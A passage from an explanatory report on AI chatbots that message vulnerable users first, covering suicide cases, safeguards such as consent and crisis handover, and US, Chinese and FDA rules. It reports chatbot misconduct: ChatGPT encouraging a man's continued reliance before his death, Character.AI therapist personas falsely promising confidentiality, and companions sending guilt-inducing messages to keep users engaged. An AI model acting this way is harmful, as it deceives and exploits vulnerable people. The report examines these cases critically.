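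In the Reddit analysis, some people confide in a chatbot because they think it won't report them, which makes it hard to choose between these positions. If they knew it could alert someone, a few might tell a person instead, as Reiley hopes, but others might tell nobody. An alert can help only those who still confide in the chatbot, and nobody knows how many people would respond in each way.

A chatbot that waits for the user and alerts nobody could still encourage the user to involve other people. Whiteside said ChatGPT missed a chance to help Rottenberg find a way to tell her therapist or parents. Users in the Reddit analysis were already getting help from chatbots with difficult messages. ChatGPT could have offered to help Rottenberg write two sentences to show her therapist. She might have refused, but the offer wouldn't have broken her trust.

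### What one case can show

Rottenberg's case shows that a person can tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, receive reasonable-sounding advice and a crisis number, and die without anyone else finding out. The chat log is also better evidence of what ChatGPT wrote than memory would be.

Rottenberg's case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. She was deeply ashamed of her condition, according to her mother, and might have hidden it anyway. The case also can't show how often this happens. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than 1.35 million people a week by MPR News's calculation. Some of them may have been helped, but the news is unlikely to report those cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem,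 and noted that systematic studies were lacking.

Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, but other families have, alleging that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. One of the lawsuits against OpenAI concerns Austin Gordon, who had confided in ChatGPT for months before he died. 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'* quotes ChatGPT telling him, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do."

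Neither of these two deaths is known to have involved proactive contact. Rottenberg wrote first in the exchanges that MPR News describes, and the message to Gordon was a reply. The clearest accounts of harm from unrequested messages are those of the two women with romantic companions, and neither reported anything close to fatal. But this is weak evidence that such messages are safe, because ChatGPT mostly waited for users at the time, and a relative reading a chat log might not see which messages had arrived as notifications.

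## Safeguards and legal duties for agents that contact vulnerable users

A company that lets an agent contact users first can limit when it writes, which topics it raises and what happens after a user gives a worrying answer. Most of these safeguards are cheap to build, but each can also block a message that would have helped. Researchers have rarely tested them separately, so the arguments for them rely mainly on users' complaints and reasoning about what could go wrong.

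### When the agent may write

With opt-in consent, the agent sends nothing until the user has asked for messages. This protects people who only wanted a private journal, but people who would benefit may never turn the messages on. The former patients in Jerome Motto's trial hadn't asked for the letters they received, and the letters may have saved some of their lives. Asking everyone during sign-up, with neither answer preselected, would reach more people than an option in a settings menu.

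The company should ask for separate consent to writing reminders, personal check-ins and alerts to other people. A user who agrees to a nine o'clock writing reminder hasn't agreed to a message about their divorce. Ding and colleagues argue, as a principle rather than a finding, that consent, uncertainty, safety, reversibility and user control should limit any support an agent gives.

Quiet hours keep an agent's messages from waking people or prompting a disclosure when no human is available to respond. Users lose little, because the agent can still answer anyone who writes to it at 3 am. The evidence for quiet hours is limited, though. Some MindScape users seemed to like its 11 pm check-in, so it makes sense to let people set the hours themselves.

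A cap on message frequency has better support. ComPeer's testers complained about too many messages, and caring contacts are far less frequent. But an agent limited to two messages a day can't ask about the user's exam if it has already sent a greeting and a comment about the weather. Designers could reserve some of the messages for events the user has mentioned.

The cap should also cover every channel. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two US consumer groups, found that Character.AI sends follow-up emails prompting users to continue their conversations. A limit on phone notifications wouldn't affect these emails.

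If an agent stops writing when a user doesn't reply, messages don't pile up on someone who has lost interest or can't face answering. But a strict rule like Project Omni's also cuts off people who stopped writing because they were getting worse. The agent could at least tell the user: "These messages will stop now. You can turn them back on here." The user then knows why the messages ended and doesn't have to reply.

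### What the agent may bring up

Limits on memory prevent an agent from raising a painful subject at a bad moment, or where someone else can read it. One rule is to let notifications mention only events that the user has asked the agent to follow up on, and to keep anything more sensitive inside the app until the user opens it. Under this rule, the agent can ask fewer of the personal questions that ComPeer's users seemed to like. Users also need a way to correct or delete what the agent has stored, or it may keep asking about a relationship that has ended.

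An agent should check on the user's state before asking deeper questions. If it plans to ask about a bereavement, it could first ask, "Do you have the energy for a harder question tonight?" This keeps it from asking an exhausted person about the worst part of their week. MindfulDiary used a stricter check that closed the journal to patients at high risk. A gentler check would change the question instead, for example to "Who could you call tonight?" Kim and colleagues didn't compare the two, so it's unclear which is safer.

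### Handing over to a person

Handover alerts a human when a user is in danger. It is also the most expensive safeguard, judging by how often staff had to step in during the Therabot trial. A company that can't provide staff overnight should tell users, because someone who thinks a person is reading may wait for that person instead of calling a helpline.

The agent also has to be honest about privacy. Hengesbach and Winters tested five popular therapist characters on Character.AI, and all five claimed that conversations were confidential. One promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company's terms allow it to share user data with third parties. An agent that might alert someone can't honestly make that promise either.

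The best evidence for handover is indirect, because the military trial of caring texts tested the whole programme and didn't measure the effect of the staff's phone calls separately.

### A user who wrote of hopelessness and went quiet

Suppose a woman who uses a journaling agent wrote last night, "I can't see anything getting better." She didn't mention suicide. The agent replied, and at noon today it sent its usual short message. It is now seven in the evening and she hasn't answered. When she signed up, she named her sister as someone the company could contact.

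A strict stopping rule would require the agent to send nothing. The user may be at work, feel better or be embarrassed about last night, in which case another message is unnecessary at best. But if she is in danger, the agent has ignored what may be the only warning anyone has had. She may also notice that it wrote to her every evening until she admitted how bad things were, and then stopped.

A light check-in, such as "No need to reply. You can write here tonight if you'd like to," does little harm if she doesn't need it. It doesn't mention last night, so it is safe to show on a locked screen, and like a caring letter, it doesn't need a reply. But if she stays silent, the agent learns nothing new.

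Crisis resources give a user a way to reach a trained person immediately. But a helpline number sent alone can feel like a brush-off, and a user who was only having a bad evening may regret having been honest. A number also isn't enough for everyone. ChatGPT gave one to Sophie Rottenberg, who later died by suicide.

Alerting her sister is the only option that could bring someone to her door. It is also the only one the company can't take back, because her sister will then know that she wrote something alarming in a private journal. She agreed to an emergency contact months ago, but she may not want this shared, and the two may no longer be on good terms.

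The agent should probably send one light check-in, keep crisis contacts a tap away in the app, and not send an alert. If she had written last night that she had a plan or meant to act on it, the agent should have responded then, because waiting for her to go quiet would have delayed help by a day.

The agent should also have prepared last night for the possibility that she wouldn't reply today. It could have asked directly whether she was thinking about suicide, and then asked, "Would you like a message tomorrow? If you haven't answered by evening, should your sister know?" If she had said yes, she would have agreed in advance to have her silence treated as a signal, and alerting her sister now would be justified.

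### How many alerts would be false

Most alerts based on silence would be about people who are not in immediate danger. In an invented example, 1,000 users wrote of hopelessness last night, and 20 of them are in immediate danger today. If 60% of those 20 and 30% of the other 980 don't write today, only 12 of the 306 silent users are in danger. If half of the people in danger and 1% of the others stated a plan or an intention to die last night, about half of those who did so are in danger. The real numbers would vary between products.

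| Rule for alerting the named person | Alerts | In danger | False alarms | In danger but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has gone quiet | 306 | 12 | 294 | 8 |
| Everyone who stated a plan or intent | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first rule finds two more people in danger but also raises 284 more false alarms. Only about one alert in 25 is right. If just two of the 1,000 users were in danger instead of 20, about one in 250 would be.

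A death is far worse than 25 awkward phone calls, but an alert doesn't always prevent a death. If alerts saved one in ten of the people they correctly identified as in danger, there would be about 245 false alarms for each life saved. Relatives who got several false alarms might stop taking the alerts seriously.

Alerts can also discourage people from confiding in the agent. If a quarter of those in danger stopped confiding because they feared an alert, the first rule would find nine people instead of 12. The five who stopped would also lose any help they got from the conversation, though some might talk to a person instead.

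The same numbers support sending the check-in. It would go to the same 306 people, but the 294 who are safe would only get one message they didn't need.

### What US state laws cover

In *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 US states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 and found the laws more alike than different. Most of the laws' duties concern what a chatbot says once someone is talking to it.

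The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and its ability to meet social needs. An agent that writes first will normally reply as well, so the law covers it. The company must have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, which would include unrequested messages. But the law does not limit when or how often a chatbot may write.

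New York's law is more relevant because it defines an AI companion partly by whether it asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", according to the copy in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). An agent doesn't have to write first to meet this criterion, since a question can be unsolicited in the middle of a chat. The law doesn't restrict these questions, but it requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which need not appear more than once a day, that the user isn't talking to a human. If a check-in starts the interaction, the notice should arguably come with it. The crisis duty, which the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out, applies to suicidal thoughts or self-harm "expressed by a user".

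The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses a similar definition and has a stronger crisis rule. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the protocol must provide for further intervention based on clinical best practice. When a minor tries to end a conversation, use the service less or delete their account, the company must take reasonable steps to prevent unsolicited messages that simulate distress or loneliness. This rule would apply to many of the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues found. It is less clear whether it would apply to a message sent after three days of silence, because the minor hasn't said they want to leave.

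The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a company to take reasonable measures against "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" if it knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the enacted law includes this rule. A message such as "Come back and tell me about your day" would break it, while "Your revision plan is ready" probably wouldn't. "How did your exam go?" is a borderline case.

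California's second law, SB 1119, is the most specific. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 10, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies must turn off push notifications for users under 18, and only a parent can turn them on. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that children need to return often or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

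Memory is also off by default, although companies may leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds with controls, such as blocking recall of high-risk topics. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so an agent could still take into account that a child expressed hopelessness the night before.

A company that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm can either notify a linked parent, unless that risks serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. According to *SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to notify parents within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a listed harm. That broader trigger would have produced many more false alarms. But the draft restricted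 notifications to children less, barring them only during certain hours.

SB 1119 doesn't define push notifications, so its rule on them may not cover emails like Character.AI's. It also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including break reminders. If the deletion takes effect in January 2027, as is usual for California laws, neither the old duties nor the new ones will apply until July.

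| Law | In force from | Limit on messages the user didn't ask for | What triggers the crisis duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | None | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | None on timing or frequency | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Minors: no guilt-inducing messages when they try to leave | User expresses suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent; more if it continues |
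| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Minors: no prompts to return for emotional support | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders |
| California SB 1119 | July 2027 (main duties) | Under-18s: push notifications off unless a parent allows them | Company finds a credible, imminent threat |

None of these laws would clearly require the company to do anything about the woman who went quiet, because she is an adult, she didn't mention suicide, and silence isn't an expression of suicidal thoughts.

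The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which Senator Markey introduced in March, would impose the strictest limits. It would have the Federal Trade Commission ban nearly all chatbot notifications to known minors. It would also ban any output "absent a user-initiated input", which describes proactive contact almost exactly. The bill went to committee and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

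### Limits on AI therapy, China's draft and the FDA

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act regulates the service, so it covers a therapeutic message whether the agent or the user writes first. It exempts peer support but defines it as support from people with lived experience, so an AI peer with an invented personal history would have trouble qualifying. Maine passed a similar limit in 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

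The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed much more intervention in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. A human would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact, but only if the user explicitly says they intend suicide or self-harm. The draft would also bar companies from designing services to replace social contact or create dependence, which could apply to re-engagement messages. As a draft, it shows the regulator's approach but doesn't establish companies' current duties.

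In the United States, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any such device by then. The committee can't make rules, so the meeting set none for unrequested messages. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, so an app that claims to treat depression could need authorisation whether or not it messages users first.

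### Objections to the rules

Some critics worry that such rules will cut people off from help. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. SB 1119 instead lets children keep using companion chatbots but restricts the chatbots' features. But a teenager without a linked parent account can't turn on a nightly reminder to write, and teenagers whose parents dismiss their problems may want one most. They can still open the app themselves, but those who are depressed may not do so.

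In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF prefers parental controls to bans on particular features. It agrees that a companion that becomes "sad" when a user doesn't log in is harmful, but says some rewards are useful, such as celebrating a good grade. SB 1119 partly follows this approach by letting parents turn on notifications. However, controls work only if parents use them, so the default settings will apply to many children.

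Rules for minors also affect adults' privacy. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony on an earlier version of Washington's bill, argued that heightened duties towards known minors push companies to verify everyone's age. Under SB 1119, companies can avoid this by giving every user the protections for children. But a company that did so could not turn on notifications for an adult unless it actually knew that they were an adult, so an adult who wanted check-ins might still have to prove their age.

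The cost of compliance could favour large companies. According to the California committee's analysis, the American Innovators Network objected that SB 1119 would burden start-ups disproportionately. The final law exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. This exemption addresses the objection, but it leaves most small makers of companion apps without an outside check for five years.

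Finally, a company may escape a rule by changing how it describes its product. For example, the maker of a journaling app could remove the word "depression" from its advertising and keep sending users the same messages. The FDA generally doesn't regulate low-risk products if their makers promote them only for general wellness, and Illinois exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy.

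Companion laws are harder to avoid because they mostly depend on what a product does, but their exemptions differ. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so a work coach that asks about its users' feelings might be exempt because of how it is marketed. Washington removes the exemption for productivity bots if they sustain a relationship and are likely to provoke emotional responses. That test is vaguer, as critics complain, but a company can't regain the exemption just by rewriting its app store description.
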